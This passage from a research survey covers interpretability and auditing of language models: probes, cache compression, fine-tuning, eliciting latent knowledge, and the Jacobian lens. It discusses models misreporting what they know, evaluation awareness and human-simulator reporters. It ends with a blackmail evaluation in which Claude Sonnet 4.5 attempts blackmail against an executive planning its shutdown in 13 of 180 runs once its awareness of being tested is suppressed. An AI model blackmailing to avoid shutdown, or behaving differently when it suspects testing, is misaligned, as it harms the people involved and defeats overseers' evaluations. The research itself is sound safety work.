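The method keeps the entries with the highest expected weight, after allowing for the size of their values. This favors typical queries, so an entry that matters only for a rare query will score low.

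Studies disagree about how well a cache can be compressed by estimating future queries. In Devoto and colleagues' tests with the question hidden, Qwen3-8B scored 94.7 with half its cache and 95.3 with all of it. Luo and colleagues found that the method did worse on average than their simple rules. Hiding the question reduced the method's lead by only 0.024 in their tests, but it lowered the method's score by 21.7 points in one *VarRate* (2026) test that kept 20% of the cache. *VarRate* attributes the drop to estimating future queries from text that ordinarily includes the question.

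Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *KVzip*, tried to compress a cache so that it would work for any question. They reasoned that if the model can reproduce the whole text from a cache, it should also be able to answer any question about the text from that cache. KVzip has the model repeat the text and keeps the entries that receive the most attention while it does so. Keeping about 30% of the cache barely reduced performance on most of 12 benchmarks. When the researchers instead used SnapKV to compress a cache for one question and then reused it for others, accuracy dropped even with 90% of the entries kept.

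Preparing for everything stops working when there is very little space. *Rehearse Everything, Remember Nothing* (Shi, 2026) compared KVzip+, a refined version of KVzip, with Attic-KV. In Attic-KV, the model writes six questions that a reader is likely to ask, answers them by quoting the text, and rereads tokens with unusual keys. The method then keeps the entries that received the most attention during these steps.

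The next table gives scores for Qwen3-8B on RULER texts of about 4,000 tokens, with the question hidden. The SnapKV and Expected Attention figures for 10% and above come from Devoto and colleagues, and the rest come from Shi, so small differences in set-up may affect the comparison.

| Share of cache kept | SnapKV | Expected Attention | KVzip+ | Attic-KV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.7 | 94.7 | – | – |
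| 25% | 33.1 | 88.3 | – | – |
| 10% | 19.2 | 65.4 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| 5% | 14.9 | 9.2 | 58.6 | 82.1 |
| 3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 31.5 | 73.4 |

Lack of space doesn't fully explain the low scores at 5%. When Shi chose which entries to keep by having the model read the question followed by the correct answer, a 5% cache scored 93.5, compared with 94.7 for the full cache. When the model read only the question, the 5% cache scored 47.0, because the model attends to the requested fact mainly while producing the answer.

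Shi also directly tested expected and unexpected questions. The model copied out every sentence it identified as stating a specific fact, and Shi used only this list to decide which 5% of the cache to keep. Scores were between 94.7 and 96.5 on tasks where the list included 96–97% of the planted facts, but 0.0 and 6.5 on two tasks where the list included only 14–15%.

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, trained a small cache for each document instead of selecting entries from the original cache. Training the cache to predict the document's text let the model reproduce the document almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but the model answered other kinds of question badly. The researchers then had the model generate conversations about the document, and trained the cache on them to match the predictions the model makes when given the full document. With this cache,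 the model was as accurate as with the full text and used 38.6 times less memory on average.

Starting the generated conversations from five kinds of request instead of one raised accuracy on questions about medical records from 43.6% to 48.4% and a translation score from 24.1 to 32.0, but made no clear difference on questions about scientific papers. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite facts stored in their weights but could not use them until they had trained on varied text.

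Reproducing the text was a good guide for KVzip but a poor training task for a cartridge. A likely reason is that KVzip only selects among entries that the model computed in its usual way, and the model's training had already made those useful for many questions. Training a cartridge changes the entries themselves, and if the only task is reproducing the text, nothing rewards keeping them useful for anything else.

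### Thinking before the question arrives

A model can also draw inferences from a text before it receives a question. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) split mathematics problems into a description and a question. The model first received only the description and wrote down inferences that might be useful. It then received the question along with its notes.

One of their problems describes a game in which two players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. A model could work out in advance that the second player wins whenever the stack size leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. The model then only has to count if the question is how many stacks of up to 2,024 tokens the second player can win, but that result doesn't help if the question is how many different ways a game can unfold.

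Preparation let models reach the same accuracy with about a fifth of the computation after the question arrived. When ten questions were about the same description, it also cut the average cost per question by a factor of 2.5, assuming computation costs ten times as much while a user is waiting. When the models could think at length after seeing the question, preparation helped less and sometimes slightly reduced accuracy.

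Lin and colleagues then sorted the questions into five groups by the probability another language model assigned them, given the description. The more predictable the question, the more preparation improved accuracy. However, the predictable questions were also much simpler, so predictability may not be the only cause.

### Transformers that keep the whole cache

An ordinary transformer keeps its whole cache, so a wrong answer from a compressed cache doesn't show that the model had discarded anything. Wentworth's condition that a system has to give something up to keep information doesn't apply to cache entries once the model has computed them. The compression experiments show how little of the cache a model needs for one particular answer, but the model may need the other entries to answer different questions.

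Kim and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, with its full cache, refused to give out a person's phone number that appeared in the prompt, but gave the number after KVzip had removed 60% of the cache. Their benchmarks would not have revealed this change. This is only one case, but it suggests that compression can preserve the facts in a text while changing how a model behaves. An auditor who tests a model with its full cache may therefore see different behavior than users of a deployed version that compresses the cache.

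Keeping the whole cache also makes the model's later answers harder to interpret. If an auditor asks at the end of a conversation whether it was a test, the model can go back over the text and work out the answer then. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model had worked this out earlier, when it could have affected its behaviour. The activations at earlier positions are better evidence, because the model computed them before the auditor asked.

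## What probes find in models that were never asked

Suppose researchers want to fit a linear probe that reads the tense of a sentence. They run several thousand sentences through a network and record the activations h at one layer and position. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that the probe's output,

σ(w·h + b),

is close to 1 for sentences in the past tense and close to 0 for the rest. (σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.) Finally, they test the probe on new sentences.

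A probe can do well even if the network doesn't use tense in its own task. The probe might have learned to work out tense by itself, or it might be reading something correlated with tense. Even if the activations do encode tense, the rest of the network may not use it.

### Probes that do the work themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn without help from the network. They fitted probes to read each word's part of speech, out of 45 categories, from the language model ELMo. They also fitted the same kinds of probe to a control task, in which each word was given a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have represented these random labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the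 real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe predicted parts of speech no better than the linear one, but it memorised most of the random labels, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

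*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random label never depends on context, so a probe does best by memorising each word's label. Researchers have since adapted the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an internal state from one run of a model into another would succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the text, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of their main probes beat this control.

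Comparing a probe with one trained on random labels doesn't rule out that it relies on a correlated property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may rely mainly on the word's identity, because most words usually belong to one category.

### Testing whether the network uses a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing a property and watching what happened to the network's own task. They fitted a linear probe with a direction w of length 1, and deleted that direction from the activations:

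h → h − (h·w)w.

They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common class. Then they measured how often BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before they removed anything.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
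|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 categories | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Where phrases start | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Where phrases end | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy when the input included the word it had to predict. With that word hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. BERT therefore seems to make some use of phrase boundaries when predicting hidden words.

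The large effects in the table are less reliable than they look. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and needed to delete 765 directions from 768-dimensional activations to remove the 45 parts of speech. Deleting 765 random directions did even more damage. The paper then tried a gentler method, which deletes one direction per category, based on the difference between that category's average activations and the average for the rest. Word accuracy fell from 94.1% to 65.4%, while deleting 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. BERT does use parts of speech, but the original method greatly exaggerated how much.

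Causal patching replaces activations instead of deleting them. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used three runs of a model to find where it processes a fact:

1. They gave it a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded its internal states.
2. They gave it a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France", and recorded those too.
3. They ran the false statement again, but replaced the state at one layer and position with the state from the true statement.

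If replacing a state shifts the model's output towards "true", that state carried information that the answer depends on. The states with this effect were at the city, the country and the last position.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested the Pythia language models at eight points in their training by pushing their activations along the direction a probe reads. Probes could read the chosen properties almost perfectly from the first of these points onward. But in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, pushing along the probe's direction changed the answers no more than pushing in a random direction.

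This doesn't show that the models ignored the properties, because the best direction for reading a property may not be the one the network uses. Suppose two activations are h₁ = y + n and h₂ = n, where y is the property and n is noise. The best probe computes h₁ − h₂, which equals y. If the network's answer is h₁ + h₂, it also depends on y, although noisily. But pushing the activations along the probe's direction raises h₁ and lowers h₂ by the same amount, so the answer stays the same.

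### Properties that could not help with the task

In natural language inference, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, made versions of a standard training set, each with one linguistic property held constant. For tense, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past, about 70,000 out of 393,000. Because tense was always the same, it couldn't help a network choose between answers. For comparison, they trained networks on an equally large sample in which tense varied.

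They then froze the networks and fitted probes to tell past from present in other sentences. No verb appeared in both the probes' training and test sentences, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising a list of verbs. The researchers did the same for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural. The table shows probe accuracy for one type of recurrent network, where guessing would score 50%. "Word vectors" are the lists of numbers that represent each word at the network's input.

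| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained word vectors, property fixed | Random word vectors, property varied | Random word vectors, property fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

The probes did almost as well when the property was fixed. They would have done much worse if networks stored only what training rewards. The 82.9% score on the ordinary network doesn't show that it relies on tense, since probes scored the same on a network that had no use for tense.

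This experiment has a weakness as a test of the discarding claim. Tense didn't vary in training, so encoding it took up no information there, and even an information bottleneck wouldn't have penalized it. Training therefore gave the network no reason to either keep or discard the distinction.

Ravichander and colleagues also ran an artificial task that avoids this weakness. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings, so its presence varied but had nothing to do with the answer. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance. The probes did worse on smaller networks, although those networks did the task just as well. This fits the toy model of superposition, in which a network benefits from dropping an unneeded feature only when it is short of room.

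Reward could still explain these results. The networks may have inherited tense from their word vectors, which were trained earlier on which words tend to appear together. Starting from random word vectors removed about 60% of the above-chance accuracy for tense, and about a third for the number of the subject. The query distribution therefore has to include every stage of training. Kleinman and colleagues' results support this, since their networks kept information about colour after it stopped being useful. Inheritance matters even more for language models, because predicting text rewards tense, number and much else.

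Inheritance from the word vectors can't explain why accuracy remained between 63% and 69% when those vectors were random. The network may store the property as a by-product of learning something useful. It has to represent words to compare two sentences, and the forms of words carry tense and number. If that explanation is right, reward does shape what a network stores, but we can't identify everything it stores from a list of the questions it was trained on.

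The probes were neural networks with 200 hidden units, so they might also have computed the property themselves. However, Ravichander and colleagues found in the artificial task that larger probes were not consistently more accurate. Some of what a probe reads may also not come from training, since Hermann and Lampinen could read colour perfectly from an untrained network.

Reward may have more influence on how easy information is to read. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes of language models identify the input word easily in the earliest layers, worst around the middle of the network, and somewhat better again in later layers.

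### Comparing probes with a model's own answers

With a language model, researchers can also ask in words for the property they are probing, as Laubrock did with the German texts by people and AI. These were chat messages cut to 25 words, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. The measure was

d′ = √2 · z(AUC),

where AUC is the chance that a random AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a random human text, and z converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 is chance, 1 means that 76% of pairs are in the right order, and a negative value means that most are in the wrong order.

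The probes' median d′ was 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 1.73 on the chats, so the probes may have been detecting ordinary features of style. The models' own answers often scored near zero or below. After post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, Qwen3 8B's answers scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments, meaning it ordered only 24% of pairs correctly. The answer scores are based on the probabilities the models gave to "AI" and "human", because many models gave nearly every text the same one-word answer.

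Across six families of models, post-training lowered the sensitivity (d′) of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). A drop of this size would take a model from ordering 50% of pairs correctly, which is chance, to about 40%. With the original prompt, sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, but it fell with all three of Laubrock's prompts in only 8 of them.

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes reached the maximum d′ of 4.54 in every base model, and at least 4.31 after post-training. The answers varied far more:

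| Model | d′ of answers before post-training | d′ of answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The Gemma base models rarely answered with "true" or "false", so their first figures are less certain. Some base models may have been responding only to whether the city and country belong together, ignoring the "not". Laubrock fitted a probe to ordinary statements in the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, and the probe ranked false negated statements above true ones.

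The questions the model was trained on may explain why the two judgments moved in opposite directions. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations that OLMo 2's developers used for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The search found 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. It could have missed requests with unusual wording, and it can't show which examples caused the change.

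### Changing what is represented and changing what is read

Suppose a model's answer is v·h, where h is its representation of a text and v is the readout. Fine-tuning could change the answer by changing either one. Copying internal states between the original and fine-tuned versions of the model can show which changed. Training a new probe can't, because the probe learns its own v instead of using the model's.

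Laubrock did this at the middle layer of Apertus, using the textbook summaries. The fine-tuned version here had been through only the supervised stage.

| Version that answers | States copied from the other version | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 0.43 |
| Base | those of the text | 0.43 |
| Base | those of the question after the text | −0.42 |
| Fine-tuned | none | −0.04 |
| Fine-tuned | those of the text | −0.11 |
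| Fine-tuned | those of the question after the text | 0.41 |

The two versions' representations of the text were interchangeable at this depth, but the versions differed in what information from the text had reached the later positions. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

Fine-tuning changed more than the last steps. In the lower layers of Apertus, the text's own states carried part of the difference. When Laubrock joined the first 8 layers of the fine-tuned Apertus to the other 24 layers of the base model, d′ fell to −0.50, below that of either version. The early weights were therefore enough to spoil the judgment, although a score lower than both versions' also suggests that such hybrids have problems of their own.

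In OLMo 2, fine-tuning changed how the model represents negated statements. Copying the fine-tuned model's states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement, so the base model's later layers could already process a negated statement correctly when it was represented in the right form. In Apertus, copying the statement's states never produced more than 23% of the improvement, and by layer 10, copying the states after the statement produced 96%.

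Whether fine-tuning has changed a representation or a readout therefore depends on where one looks. The states at the question are a readout of the text, but later layers also use them as a representation. An auditor who wants to know how a model interpreted a document may do better to probe the document's own positions. Probes fitted to one version of a model worked almost as well on the other version at those positions, but much less well at the last position. In four of the six families, even newly fitted probes recovered less information about authorship at the last position after post-training, for at least one kind of text.

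### Redirecting the readout with 2,000 examples

Laubrock then changed the training data. Each run fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations, and most runs added about 2,000 judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a news article. The labels were correct in one condition, random in another, and based on a stereotype in a third, where the more formal articles were labelled as AI.

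| Judgments added | New articles of the same kind | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Stereotyped labels | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers about who wrote newspaper segments and textbook summaries, including texts from AI models that had not written any of the training articles. But probes detected authorship about as well as before, so the training had mainly taught the model to use information it already had.

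The same training made the answers on chats worse than chance, because the features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chats. A probe fitted to news articles in the base model also tended to score human writing in chats as more AI-like than AI writing (d′ = −0.44). After training with correct labels, the model's answers to individual chats had a correlation of 0.68 with this probe's scores, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. Training a model on a question can therefore tie its answers to a feature that works on the training examples but misleads elsewhere, even though a probe fitted to the new material still succeeds.

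The experiment doesn't explain why the official post-training made authorship judgments worse. The 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce that decline.

### What fine-tuning erases and what it leaves

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, studied how long a network keeps something it has stopped using. They trained small transformers on an invented grammar in which each symbol had several interchangeable forms, like synonyms, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these synonyms. The networks soon stopped producing the missing synonyms. But when one appeared in the context, it still produced almost the same activations as a synonym still in use, so the networks could still interpret it. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

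The explanation they propose is that fine-tuning pushes the network to stop producing the deleted synonyms, but on average neither preserves nor damages its ability to interpret them. Random variation between training batches slowly wears that ability away. Each training step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η. After t steps in a consistent direction, the weight has moved about ηt, but after t steps in random directions it has typically moved only η√t. Moving a distance D therefore takes

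D/η steps under a consistent push, and D²/η² steps under random drift.

Cutting the learning rate to a third should triple the time it takes to suppress the behaviour, but multiply the time it takes to lose the representation by nine. The experiments matched both predictions. Strong weight decay made the model lose the representation sooner, and a penalty for moving away from the original weights could prevent this.

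A similar sequence appeared in a small model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representation of French deteriorated only after that. Until then, a little French training restored the language immediately. Larger models for writing code showed the same separation only in limited cases.

Studies of released language models mostly find that post-training leaves existing information in place. Du and colleagues mapped where Llama-3.1-8B processes facts, and the maps for the base and post-trained versions correlated at 0.98 or higher. States copied from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained one, but copying in the other direction often failed, so post-training had added new representations while preserving the old ones. The direction that separates true from false statements also stayed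 much the same, but the direction for refusing harmful requests changed, as expected, since post-training is meant to instil refusal.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), cited in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), found that probes fitted to a base model often work on its instruction-tuned version. A model may also represent whether someone is evaluating it, a distinction that matters to auditors, before post-training begins. Laubrock cites work by Heidari and colleagues, who followed this representation in one model and found that the base model already had it and that supervised fine-tuning made it stronger.

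## Putting auditors' questions to models not trained to expect them

A model can represent that someone is evaluating it and still give no sign of this when an auditor asks. Suppose a language model is handling email for a company that an auditor has invented. After the model has read a few dozen messages, the auditor asks, "Are these emails real?" to find out whether it represents the company as fictional. The model answers yes. Four things could explain this answer.

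The model may never have computed that the emails are fake, even though its activations preserve the clues in the text. If so, a simple probe fitted to other real and fake emails should fail to identify these as fake at any layer.

The model may have computed the answer to an auditor's question and then lost it. A probe would then find the answer in some middle layer but not at the point where the model forms its reply. Colour information similarly faded from the last layer of Kleinman and colleagues' checkerboard networks.

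The information may also survive up to that point in a form that the readout doesn't use. A probe would find it there, but the model would answer wrongly however the auditor worded the question. A little training on the question should then make the model's answers more accurate without making the probe more accurate, which is roughly what happened when Laubrock trained a model to judge authorship.

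Finally, the readout may be able to use the information while the model misreports it, perhaps because training penalized similar admissions. Indirect questions might then reveal the information. For example, the model might answer that the emails are real but, when asked to advise a new colleague, write that there is no point in phoning the company's customers.

| Why the question fails | Probe in middle layers | Probe where the model forms its reply | Indirect questions |
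|---|---|---|---|
| The model never computed the answer | fails | fails | fail |
| It computed the answer and dropped it | succeeds | fails | fail |
| It holds the answer in a form the readout doesn't use | succeeds | succeeds | fail |
| It misreports an answer that is available | succeeds | succeeds | succeed |

Real results will be messier than this table. A probe may succeed by picking up the auditor's writing style, or fail because it is too simple. An indirect question may also prompt the model to work out the answer on the spot, and auditors can rule this out only by using activations from before the question.

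### Eliciting latent knowledge

The auditor in this example at least knows that the emails are fake. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider cases where nobody can check the answer. Their example is SmartVault, an AI system that guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each of many possible action sequences, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences produce a reassuring video only because they include tampering with the camera. The model must somehow have taken the tampering into account to predict that video, but the video doesn't show the tampering.

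One could add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in words. People would train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to judge, and hope that it also answered honestly about situations too complex for them to judge.

Even if people label every example correctly, this training can't separate a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents, from a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe after watching the video. In the email example, the direct translator would report that the emails are fake whenever the model represents them that way, while the human simulator would do so only if a human reader would notice. If people mislabel even one training example, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

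Christiano and colleagues considered a series of possible remedies and looked for a way each could fail. One is to have people with inside knowledge label the examples. The auditor who wrote the emails can label examples that would fool any other reader, and an ordinary human simulator would get those wrong. But training might then produce a simulator of a more careful person, who checks for every trick people can think of. It would still miss anything that only the model could detect.

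Another remedy is to penalize complexity, because a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a translator only needs a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary may get longer as the predictor grows and its concepts move further from human ones, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. With a large enough predictor, the penalty would then favour the simulator.

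They also suggest looking for suspicious patterns across many answers. Suppose after an innocent-looking action, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief. Either would make the video look fine, so it looks fine about half the time. A person who doesn't understand the action thinks each has a 1% chance.

A direct translator would report tampering 49% of the time and, independently, a successful defence 1% of the time. A human simulator would assign the two explanations equal probability whenever the video looked fine, so it would report each about 25% of the time, but hardly ever both together. Two independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. Auditors could therefore penalize reporters whose answers exclude each other in this way. But Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a reporter might learn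 to produce the expected correlations without translating anything.

All of this assumes that the model has the knowledge auditors ask about. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't define knowledge, but it lists features of a clear case, including that the fact matters to the training loss and that something in the model's computation tracks the fact and lowers the loss by doing so. The necessity claim applies in nearly the same circumstances. SmartVault's predictor needs to represent tampering because tampering changes the video. Where the thief takes the diamond afterwards may never affect the video, so the predictor may not represent it, and even a perfect reporter would then have no answer to translate.

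### An impossibility theorem and its conditions

The human simulator began as a counterexample to particular training methods. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that a whole class of methods can't rule it out.

They distinguish truthful answers, which are correct, from honest ones, which report the model's own best guess. If o is what the model observes and Pr_A stands for the model's own probabilities, then y is an honest answer to a question about Y when

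Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible answer ŷ.

If the model assigns a 70% probability to the emails being fake, "fake" is the honest answer even if they turn out to be real. Developers can't reward honesty directly because they can't see these probabilities, but they can reward truth when they know it. This is a reasonable substitute because a model that maximizes reward will give its best guess. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful.

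The problem arises when the evaluator makes mistakes. Suppose graders always take emails with spelling mistakes to be genuine. A model that learns this pattern gets more reward by answering as the graders would than by answering honestly. Friedl and colleagues call an agent "robustly capable" if it performs optimally however the environment changes. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such agent will be an evaluation simulator, their more general term for a human simulator. Random mistakes are less harmful because the model can't predict them.

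The impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case, in which the feedback during training is perfect. It has four conditions:

- Training rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the situations used for training.
- The evaluator does make mistakes in some other situation.
- The training procedure is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, so it could produce any of them.

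Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The evaluator is always right in the training situations, so both earn the full reward. Because the feedback doesn't distinguish them, a training procedure that favors neither might produce either one. More examples of the same kind would not help, however accurate their labels were.

The theorem shows only that honesty isn't guaranteed, not that training will fail. Most of the practical uncertainty is about the indifference condition, because real training procedures are more likely to find some solutions than others. Hermann and Lampinen's networks, for instance, relied on whichever feature was easier to extract. Ordinary training might therefore favour honesty if translating the model's representation is easier than simulating a grader, and simulation if it is harder. The theorem doesn't establish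 which is easier.

Friedl and colleagues' proof also does not rule out training that uses more than the agent's behaviour, and they suggest feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internals. The proof assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Without that assumption, it may be unclear what an honest answer would even be, since the model might have no concept that corresponds to the question.

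### Probes and decoders for activations

Reading a model's activations doesn't by itself avoid the problem. The reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined already reads the predictor's internal computation. If people train it only on answers they can check, it could still use those activations to reconstruct the video and then answer as a viewer would.

An auditor needs to know whether a tool fitted to easy questions still works on hard ones. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues tested this with language models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted probes to read the correct answer, then applied them to prompts where the models answered wrongly. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the models' performance in truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit it.

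This early result was encouraging, but the design favoured the probes. The models still had to answer correctly when "Bob" was absent, so training pushed them to compute the right answer. A question that never affected any answer would be a harder test.

A probe is trained for one question, and each new question needs new labelled examples. LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead trains a second language model as a decoder. The decoder receives activations from the model under study and a question in ordinary language, and learns from examples to answer in words. Karvonen and colleagues extended this approach in 2025 with a wider range of training tasks, and called the decoders activation oracles. On four auditing tasks, their best oracles did at least as well as earlier tools that use activations.

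A decoder of this kind is itself a language model, so it can draw its own inferences from the activations. If an auditor gives it activations from the invented emails and asks whether the emails are real, it might recover the gist of the text and correctly infer from the clues that they aren't, even if the original model never made that inference. Hewitt and Liang found a simpler version of this problem in large probes, which could memorise labels that the network didn't represent.

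One check is to give the decoder the text of the emails instead of the activations. If it answers just as well, we can learn little about the original model from its success. Another is to ask about something that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues asked about facts and tendencies that researchers had fine-tuned into a model. The oracles recovered some of them, although their training had not included activations from any fine-tuned model. A decoder can't infer such facts from the prompt, so this is much better evidence that it is reading them from the activations. A third check would be to change the model's representation and see whether the decoder's answer changes too.

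Decoders can also invent answers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) warn that methods producing free-text descriptions may make up details that the activations don't support. They propose a tool that gives much less expressive answers but needs no labelled examples.

### The Jacobian lens

Their Jacobian lens estimates which words an internal state makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. Take the state h at layer ℓ and position t. A small change to it will alter the states in the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, with an entry for how strongly each activation in the earlier state affects each activation in the final one. The researchers average it over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

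J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t.

To read a particular state, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) ).

Here norm rescales the result, W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of tokens. An older method, the logit lens, omits J_ℓ and applies the last step directly. It works less well in earlier layers because they represent information differently.

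Averaging lets the lens pick up words that the model could say but isn't about to. Suppose strengthening some direction in the activations raises the score for "fake" by 4 in a quarter of contexts and does nothing in the others. The average effect is 1, so the lens can list "fake" even in a context where the direction has no effect on the output. Averaging can also hide real effects, because if the direction raised the score in half of the contexts and lowered it equally in the rest, the average would be zero.

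Each token has its own direction in the activations at each layer, and only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues define a state's J-space component as the part that a few of these directions can make up. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main model.

They then tested whether this small part controls what the model can report. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced one item with another in its activations, such as soccer with rugby. They took a representation of each item from a separate prompt and split it into its J-space component, which held 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping only the J-space component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers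 in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. When they also stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space in later layers, this rate fell to zero.

Most of the model's activity is in a form it can't report directly. The 90% figure is a share of variance, which measures how large the activations are rather than how much information they carry, so the unreportable share of the information may differ. The lens also covers only concepts with single-token names, so the reportable part is probably somewhat larger than the J-space.

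The researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a wide band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The model could still classify sentiment and find answers in a passage almost as well as before. But its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has, fell nearly to zero.

### A question can change what is reportable

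In one of their experiments, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of how long each line is. It broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers used the lens directions for numbers to try to replace any line length in the forties with one in the sixties, the line breaks didn't move.

Then they asked the model how long the lines were. In one example it answered 46, and numbers now appeared in the lens at 20 positions in the prompt. The same replacement changed its answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, it answered "F", and the replacement changed the answer to "S". They found the same pattern across 11 passages.

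The model used the line length while it was writing, but it put the number into reportable form only when a question required it. An auditor who read the lens during the writing would have found no sign of the number, and might have wrongly concluded that the model had never computed it. A correct answer afterwards would not show that the number had been available for the model's general reasoning while it was writing, either.

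Gurnee and colleagues also studied a case similar to the one with the invented company. In a scenario that tests whether a model will resort to blackmail, Sonnet 4.5 had access to emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. While the model was still reading, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional". In 71% of runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

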